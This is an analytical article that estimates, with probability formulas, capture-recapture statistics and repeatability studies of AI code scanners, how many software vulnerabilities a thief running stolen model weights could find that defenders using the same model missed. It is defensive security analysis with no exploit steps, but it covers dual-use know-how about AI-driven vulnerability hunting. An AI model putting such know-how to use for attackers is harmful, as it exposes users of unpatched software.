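| Atefi and colleagues | Stable Chromium releases, 2008–2022 | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Stable Firefox releases, 2012–2022 | 9.3% |
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's stock of secret flaws, median share made public per year | 5.7% |
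| Ablon and Bogart | The same group's flaws in their first year | 14% to 21% |

The first-year risk of rediscovery in RAND's data is at least as high as Harvard's 12.7%, so RAND's lower figure of 5.7% doesn't mean that one team must be wrong.

The Harvard rate understates rediscovery over a full year because patches cut the counting short. The Chromium figures allow a rough correction. If 8.6% of flaws get a second report in an average of 81 days, about 34% would get one within a year at a constant pace. That is probably too high, since second reports cluster soon after the first. Still, on a like-for-like basis, public researchers seem to rediscover browser flaws faster than outsiders exposed BUSBY's secrets, perhaps twice as fast.

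Differences in who was searching, and in what they searched, could easily account for a factor of two. More than a thousand outsiders reported flaws in stable Chromium, one of the most heavily searched programs in the world, while BUSBY's exploits were spread over many vendors' products. Unlike BUSBY's flaws, those in a bug tracker were also selected by being found by someone in the reporting crowd, so others in that crowd are more likely to find them too.

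The studies also use different rules for matching flaws, and these differences don't all skew the comparison the same way. RAND's rule for exploits that chain several flaws raises its rediscovery rate. Microsoft may have merged two different flaws into one bulletin entry, which would raise Ozment's rate.

None of the bug-tracker studies measures how often reporters find the flaws that attackers use, which is what defenders most want to know. Sivagnanam and colleagues came closest. They identified 170 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited and found that these differed significantly from the ones that either Google or outsiders reported. Google's staff and outsiders also found different kinds of flaws. In stable releases, errors in handling memory buffers made up 43% of the flaws that staff found by hand and 22% of those that outsiders reported.

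Public duplicate rates therefore probably overstate the share of a human attacker's vulnerabilities that a bounty programme would find. They may well understate the share of a model thief's vulnerabilities that defenders would find, because running the same model is much closer to employing the same researcher than to using the same fuzzer.

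## The probability that two searchers find the same bug

Two copies of one model won't produce identical lists of bugs, because a model's output varies from run to run. Their overlap depends on how likely a run is to find each bug, and on how much that likelihood varies between bugs. From these likelihoods, a defender can work out how many bugs would be left for a thief to find.

### A formula for leftover bugs

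Suppose one run of the model reports bug i with probability p_i, the bug's detection probability. The defender runs the model r times and fixes every bug it reports, and the thief runs the same model s times.

The thief gets to keep bug i if all the defender's runs miss it and at least one of the thief's runs finds it. The chance that r runs all miss it is (1 − p_i)^r. The chance that at least one of s runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p_i)^s. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the bugs gives

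expected leftover bugs = Σ (1 − p_i)^r × (1 − (1 − p_i)^s)

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the runs are independent, meaning that for a bug with a known p_i, one run missing it doesn't change the chance that another run finds it. The two sides' lists can still look very alike, since both will probably find a bug with p_i = 0.9 and miss one with p_i = 0.05. Independence would fail if, say, the defender's harness skipped the same folder every time, because ten runs would then cover that folder no better than one.

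In a hypothetical codebase with 200 bugs, one run has a 0.9 probability of finding each of 50 easy bugs and a 0.05 probability of finding each of 150 hard ones. On average, it finds 45 easy bugs and 7.5 hard ones, or 52.5 in total. If each side makes one run, both find an average of 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 of the same easy bugs and 150 × 0.05² = 0.4 of the same hard ones. This overlap is about 78% of either side's list.

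| Defender's runs | Thief's runs | Bugs the thief finds | Share the defender also finds | Leftover bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52 | 78% | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 52 | 91% | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 67% | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | 199 | 55% | 89 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 | 99.6% | 1 |

Defenders who make ten runs almost certainly find all the easy bugs but only about 60 of the hard ones. A thief would then find about four of the remaining 90 hard bugs with one run, and nearly all of them with a hundred.

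The overlap falls from 78% at one run each to 67% at ten runs each, because both sides have run out of easy bugs and are finding different hard ones. If the two sides always make the same number of runs, extra searching helps the thief at first. The number of leftover bugs, which the thief has found and the defender hasn't, peaks at about 37 when each side has made 14 runs, and then falls towards zero. At the peak, each side has about an even chance of having found any given hard bug, so about a quarter of the hard bugs have been found by the thief but not the defender.

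In the last row, the thief has about one leftover bug on average, which still means a 59% chance of having at least one.

The formula can also be written as

Σ (1 − p_i)^r − Σ (1 − p_i)^(r+s)

which is the number of bugs still unfound after r runs minus the number still unfound after r + s runs. In other words, the thief's leftover bugs are, on average, as many as the new bugs the defender would have found by carrying on for another s runs. A defender whose latest run still turned up five new bugs should expect a thief's single run to turn up roughly five as well.

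### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used similar arithmetic to argue that defenders were almost certain to lose. His example supposes that Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs and that each takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, a staff with dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

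Paddy finds one of the million bugs in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 and so has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but Anderson's inputs give lower figures. If each bug takes a billion hours to find on average, ten million hours of testing should find about 1% of them, or 10,000. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, because Brian tests for 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's bug. He would need about 300 years to be 95% sure of having found it.

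Anderson considered what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find one, but Brian's chance of having found the same bug is still 1%, because it doesn't depend on the number of bugs. A new compiler might help Brian more by removing a whole class of bugs at once. He could also try to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though Anderson doubted that vendors would accept the inconvenience.

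Brian loses because all million bugs are equally hard to find. Paddy's bug is a random one of them, so Brian is no more likely to have found it than any other.

### The same easy bugs

The invented codebase shows how much this assumption matters. The average bug has a 26% chance of turning up in a run. If all 200 bugs had that chance, each side would still find about 52 bugs per run, but the two lists would overlap by only 26%. The overlap is 78% because most of the bugs one side finds are easy ones that the other side will probably find too. For one run each, the expected overlap is Σp_i² / Σp_i, which rises as the detection probabilities p_i become more unequal.

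High overlap also requires that both sides find the same bugs easy. Suppose the thief uses a different method that also has 50 easy bugs and 150 hard ones, but all of the thief's easy bugs are hard for the defender. Each side still finds 52 bugs in one run, but the overlap falls from 78% to 9%, and the thief has 48 bugs that the defender missed instead of 12. After ten defender runs, the thief would still have about 30.

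Human testers differ in which bugs they find easily. Anderson points out in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that one person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and then a second tester quickly finds several more bugs. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, reasoning that researchers look at different parts of a program, so their finds should be mostly independent. That is reasonable for many people working separately, but a thief and a defender who run the same weights should mostly find the same bugs easy to spot.

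However, a high overlap on easy bugs can hide many hard ones. Unequal probabilities make the two sides' first lists more similar, but they also make it much harder to clear the code of bugs. If all 200 bugs had a 26% chance of being found in each run, ten defender runs would leave fewer than 10 for a thief who made a hundred runs to find. In the codebase with easy and hard bugs, the same ten runs leave 89.

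Real bugs will vary more than a split into two groups allows. In the same paper, Anderson gives each bug its own detection rate and argues that, over a wide range, the chance that the next test hits a new bug falls as K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. If runs follow that rule, a thief who makes s runs can expect to find roughly K × ln(1 + s/r) bugs that a defender missed in r runs. This number depends only on the ratio of their efforts. With K = 20, equal effort leaves the thief about 14 bugs, whether both sides make a hundred runs or ten thousand. The number drops to about 2 if the defender makes ten times as many runs as the thief, and rises to about 48 if the thief makes ten times as many as the defender.

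Under the K/t rule the defender never finishes finding bugs, whereas in the invented codebase a hundred runs find almost all of them. The difference comes from the very hard bugs, and telling which case is more realistic requires data from repeated runs of real models.

### Counting frogs

Defenders want to know how many bugs remain, and ecologists have a method for a similar problem. In *The Undiscovered* (2015), Dan Geer suggested borrowing it. He was then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that serves US intelligence agencies.

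To count the frogs in a pond, catch some, mark them and let them go. A week later, catch some more and see how many have marks. If the frogs have mixed, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole pond. With n1 frogs in the first catch, n2 in the second and m marked ones among those, the estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

In Geer's example of capture-recapture, the first catch has 41 frogs and the second has 62, six of them already marked, which gives an estimated population of 424. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 377. Two runs of a model can stand in for the two catches.

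In the invented codebase, two runs find about 52 bugs each and have 41 in common. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of 67 bugs in total, but the codebase actually has 200.

The estimate goes wrong because the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. The second run finds 78% of the bugs on the first run's list, so the formula implies that one run finds 78% of all the bugs, but it actually finds 26%. The first run's list consists mostly of easy bugs, which the second run tends to find too.

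If the two searchers find different bugs easy, the formula overestimates the number of bugs rather than underestimating it. With the 9% overlap from earlier, it gives 580 bugs instead of 200.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from two overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health databases, warns that the estimate will be too low if being in one register makes a patient more likely to be in the other. The review suggests that this happens in France, because the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the other registers. Two runs of one model are a rather extreme case of this dependence, because the same model does both searches. A defender who sees both runs find the same bugs could easily conclude that the code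 is nearly free of bugs.

Geer knew that some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others. He repeated Vander Wiel and Votta's advice, from a 1993 study of design reviews, to sort faults into groups of similar difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. In principle this gives the correct counts here, 50 easy bugs and 150 hard ones, but nobody knows in advance which bugs belong in which group. Two runs also share only 0.4 hard bugs on average, so about two times in three they would share none, and the formula would divide by zero.

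More runs help. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, proposed an estimator for animals that differ in how easy they are to catch. It uses only the number that turned up exactly once (f1) and exactly twice (f2). Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, give the version for M samples:

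unseen = ((M − 1) / M) × f1² / (2 × f2)

This calculation leaves out bugs that turn up in nearly every run, which reveal little about the bugs that no run has found. For the average counts in the invented codebase, the Chao estimator gives a total of 67 bugs after two runs, 187 after five and 200 after ten. After ten runs, the only bugs that have been found just once or twice are hard ones, which all have the same detection probability.

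Bugs in real code probably differ in how likely they are to be found, and in that case the Chao estimator gives only a lower bound. Böhning and van der Heijden simulated a population of 200 in which half had a 30% chance of appearing in a sample and half had a 5% chance. The estimate was 54 too low with five samples and 34 too low with ten. Very rare bugs make the underestimate larger. If the invented codebase also contained 500 bugs with a detection probability of 0.001, it would have 700 in all, but the estimate after ten runs would be about 225.

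The defender can estimate how many bugs a single thief run would find that the defender's runs missed, without estimating the total number of bugs. *STADS* (2018), which applies the statistics of species discovery to software testing, uses the Good-Turing estimator for the chance that the next test input will reveal something new. It divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of tests. The same method works for whole runs. Suppose a defender has made ten runs, and imagine that a thief had made one of them. The defender would have missed the bugs that only that run found. Averaged over the ten runs, the number missed is the number of bugs seen exactly once divided by ten. In the invented codebase it is 47/10, or about 5, close to the 4 in the table. Very rare bugs don't distort this estimate, since a single thief run would hardly ever find them either. But the estimate covers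 only one run, and a thief with stolen weights and plenty of computers can make many more.

### Sparse or dense

Geer took up capture-recapture because Schneier had asked, in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, Schneier wrote, every fix makes software safer and may stop a rival from using the same flaw. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different flaws, and fixing a few achieves little. He thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so when one person finds a flaw, another probably soon will. The invented codebase is a crude version of this view.

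Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, argued that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six but not if there are six thousand. He believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them. The plan relied partly on rediscovery, because sellers who refused to deal with the Americans would know that somebody else might find the same flaw and sell it to the government, which would make theirs worthless.

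Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) gave a third answer. Flaws are sparse within a heavily searched project such as OpenSSL or Chrome, so finding and fixing them there works, but the world contains an enormous amount of other code. This answer seems the most sensible of the three, and it means nobody can settle the question for software as a whole.

Estimates of the number of flaws depend on assumptions. Llansó and McNeil, in *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* (2018), multiplied the size of an operating system by a typical rate of programming errors and assumed that 1% of the errors were exploitable. For a system of 50 million lines, this gave 500 to 2,450 vulnerabilities, depending on how disciplined the programmers were. They concluded that unknown flaws outnumbered known ones in four of their five scenarios. But they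 set the number of known flaws at 86, the median number discovered in one operating system in one year, assuming that new flaws appear about as fast as old ones get fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities left to find.

Claude Mythos Preview's results restarted the argument over whether vulnerabilities are finite. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, and declares that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), notes that those 271 are permanently lost to attackers. MTS's newsletter article *Cybersecurity after Mythos* takes the results as a sign that each further bug is harder to find.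 It argues that if flaws were endless, the model would have found a thousand 27-year-old bugs in OpenBSD instead of one. That argument isn't very convincing, because the same search produced several dozen other findings.

Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, come to the opposite conclusion. They work for HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and they argue that vulnerabilities were always dense and people were too slow to notice. They use another method from Geer's column, which removes the bugs found in one search and estimates the total from how many fewer the next search finds. In their hypothetical example, a first AI search finds 800 bugs and a second of equal effort finds 720 more, so the estimate is 800² / (800 − 720) = 8,000. Their real figures include the 181 working exploits that Mythos Preview produced from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine,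 where an earlier model produced two. Both models started from the same flaws, so that comparison shows how well they exploit bugs and can't be used to estimate how many bugs there are.

The number of bugs found in one search doesn't show how many remain. A model that finds 271 bugs might have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. A second search of equal effort would help distinguish these cases, though the removal method has the same weakness as counting marked frogs. In the invented codebase, the removal method also gives 67.

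### From sparse to dense sampling

Chauvin argues that AI makes searching far denser, which shifts attention from how many flaws exist to how much of the code each side searches. Chauvin calls the older, labour-limited kind of search sparse sampling, and Paddy and Brian are an extreme example. With such sparse search, (1 − p_i)^r stays close to 1 for nearly every bug, so the defender removes almost none of the bugs the attacker could find.

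Fuzzing was supposed to change this, but people have to set it up for each program, and much important code has had little of it. Attackers can also see which parts of an open-source project the fuzzers don't reach and search there. A model that reads code needs far less preparation, so defenders can run it over nearly everything. Chauvin calls this dense sampling. If defenders found every flaw, attackers would have none left to use, and searching new code before its release would keep them from getting new ones.

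Dense sampling works against the thief only when both sides make far more than 14 runs each. If they search the invented codebase equally hard, the thief is still better off at 14 runs each than at one. The supply of bugs also has to stay fixed, but Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, with bugs that grow more complex as fast as the tools improve.

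Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code that defenders reviewed with it. The reasoning is that nobody had looked at most of that code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone who reads the right lines. That is plausible, but even if the guess is correct, what a thief would find also depends on how many times they run the model. In the invented codebase, a defender who has found 75% of the bugs has left 50 hard ones. A thief will find two or three of those in one run and nearly all 50 in a hundred.

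Chauvin expects some kinds of flaw to stay hard to find by reading code, including race conditions, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. If the model can never find a flaw, a thief with the same model can't find it either. A flaw that the model finds occasionally is more useful to the thief. When the defender makes ten runs and the thief makes a hundred, the thief does best on bugs that each run has about a 2.4% chance of detecting. For any given bug of this kind, there is a 72% chance that the thief finds it and the defender misses it.

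## How far repeated runs of one model agree

Having one model scan the same code several times under the same settings is the closest laboratory equivalent to a defender and a thief using the same weights. Any two runs can represent the defender and the thief. The share of runs that report a bug also estimates the chance that a single run will find it.

Identical scans differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for testing a system's defences, describes two customers who each rescanned unchanged code with the same model and got a different number of findings. A scan involves a long series of choices, such as which file to open and which suspicion to follow. If each choice has at most a 99% chance of being repeated, two runs of 500 choices have less than a 1% chance of matching at every step (0.99^500). Lowering the model's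 temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, helps only a little. Two runs can still reach the same bug by different routes, so their lists of findings may be very similar.

### Ten scans of Pillow

The most detailed measurement comes from *The History Is the Detector* (2026), by Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research. They built a harness called BugStone-E2E, which uses 1,033 rules drawn from past security fixes to look for new flaws that resemble old ones. Ordinary code, with no AI model, lists every place where a program does something a rule covers and drops the places that are clearly harmless. A model then reads the code around each remaining place and judges whether it is a bug or a false alarm.

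Wu and colleagues tested repeatability by scanning an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first stage produced the same 8,115 candidates every time, so any difference between runs came from the model's judgments.

Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 locations as bugs, but the lists differed. Together they included 243 different locations, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. If every location had the same 55% chance of being reported in each run, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all ten runs and about one to appear in only one run. The chance of being reported must therefore vary widely between locations.

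The ten runs can be divided between a hypothetical defender and thief. Wu and colleagues report that three runs find 75.8% of the 243 locations on average and five find 85.7%. We can use figures like these to calculate how many locations would be left for the thief after the defender's runs.

| Defender's runs | Thief's runs | Thief's findings | Share the defender also has | Leftover findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
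| 1 | 1 | 134 | 76% | 32 |
| 9 | 1 | 134 | 96% | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 208 | 83% | 35 |
| 1 | 9 | 238 | 54% | 109 |

Wu and colleagues put the overlap between two single runs slightly higher, at 79%. The second row is an average. The other nine runs missed between one and ten of the thief's findings, depending on which run the thief got.

When a thief and a defender each make five runs, the thief has about as many findings that the defender missed as when each makes one. Anderson's K/t rule predicts this, and it fits the Pillow data well. With K = 47, the rule gives 33 new findings for the second run, 19 for the third, 24 for the fourth and fifth together, and 33 for the sixth to tenth. The actual averages were about 32, 18, 24 and 35. Ten runs are too few to show whether new findings eventually run out.

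Wu and colleagues used Chao2, the version of the Chao estimator for repeated samples, to estimate that this model and harness could report about 302 locations in total. If so, ten runs found 80% of them. The estimate is a lower bound, and it counts everything the setup could report, true or false, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities Pillow has.

When runs disagreed, it was almost always because the model gave different verdicts on the same code, not because the runs examined different code. In 1,087 cases, a run did not report a location that another run had reported. In 1,061 of these, the model had examined the location and called it a false alarm. In the other 26, it hadn't reached a verdict.

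Candidates in the same batch tended to change verdict together. The harness gives the model a few candidates at a time if they come from the same file and fall under the same rule, and all the contested candidates were in 153 of the 1,345 batches. This clustering doesn't change the average number of leftover findings, but it makes the number in any one theft harder to predict.

A defender can partly tell from a single run which findings are stable. Several candidates sometimes point to the same location. When the model called more than one of them a bug, the finding appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 16% for findings based on only one such judgment.

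BugStone-E2E probably makes runs agree more than they usually would, because the model doesn't choose where to look. Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, and those runs agreed much less.

### A stable core and a variable tail

In June 2026, Snyk, which sells security scanners, published a repeatability test called *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models each scan ten small JavaScript programs five times, for 250 runs in total. They compared the results with those of Snyk's own scanner, which applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time.

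When a model reported something that Snyk's scanner had also reported, it usually reported it again when the run was repeated. Counting each configuration separately, there were 158 such findings, and 134 of them appeared in all five repeats. The models also reported 161 findings that the scanner hadn't. Only 22 of these appeared in all five repeats, and 80 appeared in just one.

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, tested a harness that gives the model more freedom. One agent searches each file for bugs, looking up other parts of the code as needed, and a second agent tries to refute the first agent's findings. The researchers ran the harness five times with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on firmware for Caliptra, a chip component that checks that a server starts up with genuine software. Across the five runs, the harness reported 25 distinct issues, of which three appeared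 in every run and 16 in only one.

By those counts, any two runs shared a little under half of their issues. On average, 67% of one run's issues also appeared in at least one of the other four. On Pillow, four runs would have covered more than 90% of the issues a fifth reported.

| Test | Identical runs | Distinct findings | In every run | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Pillow | 10 | 243 | 56 (23%) | 55 (23%) |
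| Tal and colleagues, also reported by Snyk's scanner | 5 | 158 | 134 (85%) | Not stated |
| Tal and colleagues, not reported by Snyk's scanner | 5 | 161 | 22 (14%) | 80 (50%) |
| MacDonald and colleagues, Caliptra | 5 | 25 | 3 (12%) | 16 (64%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a finding has more chances to drop out over ten runs than over five. But in all three studies, some findings came up in every run and others came up only in some. A defender who makes even one run will find the bugs that come up every time, so any bugs found only by a thief with the same model and harness will be ones that come up in some runs but not others.

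The average number of bugs found per run doesn't show whether repeated runs find the same bugs. Suppose a model finds an average of 60 of a program's 100 bugs per run. If it finds the same 60 every time, a thief will find no bugs that a defender's single run missed. If it instead has a 60% chance of finding each bug on each run, a thief who makes one run will find about 24 bugs that the defender missed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends that testers report the combined findings of repeated runs as well as averages, which would distinguish these two cases.

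Agreement rates can also mislead. On Pillow, the model gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93.1% of the candidates, but most of those were places it rejected every time. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave AI agents two attempts at building a working exploit. In 42 of the 44 cases where both attempts succeeded and could be compared, they used the same weakness, but that figure excludes another 30 cases where only one attempt succeeded.

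Models also miss the same things repeatedly. In the largest of Snyk's test programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting gave the same results in all five runs, missing every path-traversal flaw that Snyk's scanner had listed. (These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.) *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) reran ten successful and ten failed attempts to find flaws in the logic of business software. Five of the successes failed the second time, but all ten failures were repeated, so a thief with the same model would probably also miss the flaws that were missed both times.

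The five lost successes also show that a list of bugs found in one run includes some lucky finds, so it makes the model look more dependable than it is.

### Real bugs or false alarms

If the tail consisted of false alarms, a thief would gain nothing from it. Snyk's results seem to suggest this, because the findings its scanner confirmed were much more stable than the rest, but part of that difference comes from the scoring. Tal and colleagues counted a confirmed finding as a match if it named the right type of flaw anywhere in the program, but required the other findings to match on type, file and line. A model that described one flaw twice but pointed to neighbouring lines could therefore add two one-off findings to the tail.

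Snyk's scanner isn't a reliable judge of what is real either, as Tal and colleagues acknowledge. They give two examples involving SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. In one program, the models reported it in all 25 runs, although the function only prints the command and there is no database. In another, they also reported it in all 25 runs, but they were probably right and the scanner had missed it. If the line numbers also stayed the same, these two cases account for 10 of the 22 stable findings outside the scanner's list. So a stable finding can be false, and Snyk's data can't show how much of the tail is real.

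The Pillow study stopped before the stage in which BugStone-E2E runs the program to check its findings. Wu and colleagues put 2,125 findings from 14 other projects through that stage, rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable, and got a crash or other direct evidence for 644. Many of Pillow's 243 findings are therefore probably false alarms too, but nobody has checked whether these are mostly in the tail.

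The Pillow data include one test on real bugs. Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were present in the version Wu and colleagues scanned. Only five reached the model, because the harness's rules and filter had excluded the other 16. The ten runs together found four of the five, but a typical run found only one. Five bugs is a tiny sample, but most of the four must have been in the tail. A defender who stopped after one scan would typically have missed about three of the four bugs that a thief could find with ten scans.

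MacDonald and colleagues have better evidence that findings which rarely recur are real bugs. Maintainers of Caliptra examined all 24 findings from the first three runs without knowing which configuration had produced them, and the final verdict on every one was that it was a genuine security-relevant bug. The findings covered 16 distinct issues. Three issues appeared in every run, accounting for nine findings, which leaves 15 findings for the other 13 issues. At least 11 of the 16 issues therefore appeared in only one run.

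"Genuine" here includes missing safeguards that matter only to someone who can physically tamper with the chip. The maintainers disagreed about six of the 24 findings, and MacDonald and colleagues settled those themselves. One maintainer, who gave more weight to whether an attacker could use a flaw on its own, rejected 32 of the 56 findings they reviewed across all the study's configurations. A thief could probably use only some of the bugs counted as genuine.

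Two other studies that scored only real flaws also found that some findings vary from run to run. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), when a model found a catalogued vulnerability in at least one of four identical passes, it missed that vulnerability in at least one other pass 62% of the time. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same model shared between 35% and 83% of their combined confirmed findings.

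Real bugs can end up in the tail because a model finds them and then wrongly rejects them. When MacDonald and colleagues tested their harness on known bugs, the searching agents found 18, and the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight of those. On Pillow, too, the model's verdict decided whether a bug made the list. Defenders might be able to shrink the tail by rerunning the judging stage on rejected candidates instead of repeating the whole search.

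All of these counts depend on how the researchers decided that two findings were the same. MacDonald and colleagues matched issues that were in the same file and within ten lines of each other. This rule can overstate how much runs agree by merging two bugs in one function, or understate it by splitting one bug that two runs reported more than ten lines apart.

### What is known about the strongest models

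A thief would want the best model available, and neither gpt-5-mini nor Gemini 3.8 Flash is close to that. Snyk's results show no simple trend of stronger models being more consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting repeated all 25 of the findings it shared with Snyk's scanner. The newer Claude Opus 4.7, on its maximum setting and at more than five times the cost, repeated 26 of 35. It also produced 36 other findings, 17 of which appeared only once. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical attempts, though Gemini came close.

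Snyk's follow-up study, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), used newer models but ran each configuration only once on each program, so its results can't show how far repeated runs agree.

The best data on a top model are about which bugs it chooses to exploit. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes giving the model a collection of crashes from an old version of Firefox and asking it to build a working exploit. Each of the 250 trials started from one of 50 types of crash. Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from.

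A defender running the same model could therefore guess which of a set of bugs a thief would exploit first. The guess would be less useful once the defender fixed the bugs, since the model also exploited others when Anthropic removed those two. Because the testers supplied all the bugs, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have found the same ones by itself.

Anthropic tests discovery separately by asking its models to find a memory flaw in fully patched open-source software without hints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports success in 78.7% of trials, about the same as for two earlier models. The model could be succeeding every time on about four targets in five, or about four times in five on every target. Even where it always succeeds, it might find a different flaw each time.

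OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra varies from run to run, at least on longer tasks. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* an average success rate of 59% on ten simulated attacks, with at least one success on nine of them. If the model had succeeded every time on those nine, the average would have been about 90%. But these were complete attacks with many steps, so some of the variation may come from runs that found the same bug and failed at a later step.

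The evidence on single bugs is anecdotal. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a known FreeBSD flaw in three attempts out of three, but the testers picked that flaw because another model had already found it. Repeated runs may find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw less often, since Anthropic describes a single attempt, out of about a thousand, as the one that found it. This doesn't mean the detection probability is 0.1%, because most of the other attempts were probably on different files. Estimating that probability would require knowing in how many attempts the model read the right file and missed the bug.

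## How much searching it would take to exhaust what a model can find

Ten scans of Pillow were too few to show whether a model eventually runs out of new findings. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of repeated runs on a benchmark of ordinary bugs. It tested how many bugs AI models could find before the developers fixed them.

### Bugs that people went on to fix

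Paina and colleagues took 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on January 1, 2025. They went through the 13,254 changes maintainers made over the next 18 months, picked out the bug fixes, and kept the 2,457 bugs that were already present in January. The models searched the January copies without access to the internet or the later changes.

When a model had to check a whole project in one session, it reported very little and found under 1% of these bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore built a harness that divides the projects into 740 small groups of files and starts a separate session for each. This raised recall (the share of known bugs found) roughly tenfold, but none of the ten models found more than 20.8% of the bugs in the full set of projects.

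Most of the models' findings weren't among the 2,457 bugs, and the best match rate for any model was 8.1%. But a finding can be real even if nobody has fixed it yet. A panel of AI models checked 900 of the findings, trying to trigger each bug, and judged about 85% of them valid.

That figure may be somewhat high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. He or she rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. When both the researcher and the panel reached a verdict, they disagreed nine times, and each time the panel had accepted a finding that the researcher rejected.

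Ordinary maintenance would fix few of the bugs a thief could find with a stolen model. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the models found would remain after ten years. Within a given type of bug, two runs of the same model typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. Defenders therefore have to run the model themselves to find the bugs a thief would find with it.

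### Still finding more after ten runs

Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, ten times on all 20 projects, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times. On average, a second run of Luna repeated 57% of a first run's findings, and a second run of Muse Spark repeated 63%.

Luna reported about 2,640 distinct findings per run and 7,472 over the ten runs. Of those 7,472, 1,783 appeared only in the last five runs. If a defender had done the first five runs and a thief the last five, the defender would have missed about 31% of the thief's findings.

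To estimate what would happen after more runs, Paina and colleagues modeled the search statistically. They gave each finding, whether a real bug or a false alarm, its own probability of being reported.

The first models fitted to the data assumed a fixed pool of findings. If every finding is equally likely to be reported, the best fit is a pool of 7,577, which would leave only 105 to discover after ten runs. That is hard to believe, because the last five runs added 1,783. A more flexible version let the probabilities vary, but it also failed a statistical test by a wide margin.

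The model that did fit, a stable-beta process, has no fixed pool of findings. A limited number of findings have a high probability of being reported, and the number grows without limit as the probability falls. The probabilities shrink fast enough that each run still reports a finite number of findings. The model fits the data for Muse Spark comfortably. Luna's fit is more marginal, with a p-value of 0.064, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for rejecting a model.

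Teh and Görür introduced the process in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior* (2009), using an imaginary restaurant with an endless buffet. The first customer tries some dishes. Each later customer takes many of the dishes that earlier customers liked, plus a few new ones. Here the customers are runs and the dishes are findings. Teh and Görür used the process to describe words in online newsgroups, where most messages share common words but new messages keep adding rare ones. *More for less* (2019) used the same kind of model to predict how many new genetic variants a larger study would find.

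Three numbers describe the process:

- α is the average number of findings per run, 2,644 for Luna.
- c affects how much runs repeat each other. For Luna it is 0.254.
- σ sets how slowly the supply of new findings dries up. For Luna it is 0.287.

The expected overlap between two runs is (1 − σ) / (1 + c), which gives 57% for Luna, as observed. After r runs, the expected number of new findings in the next run is

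α × ∏ (c + σ + j) / (1 + c + j), multiplied over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

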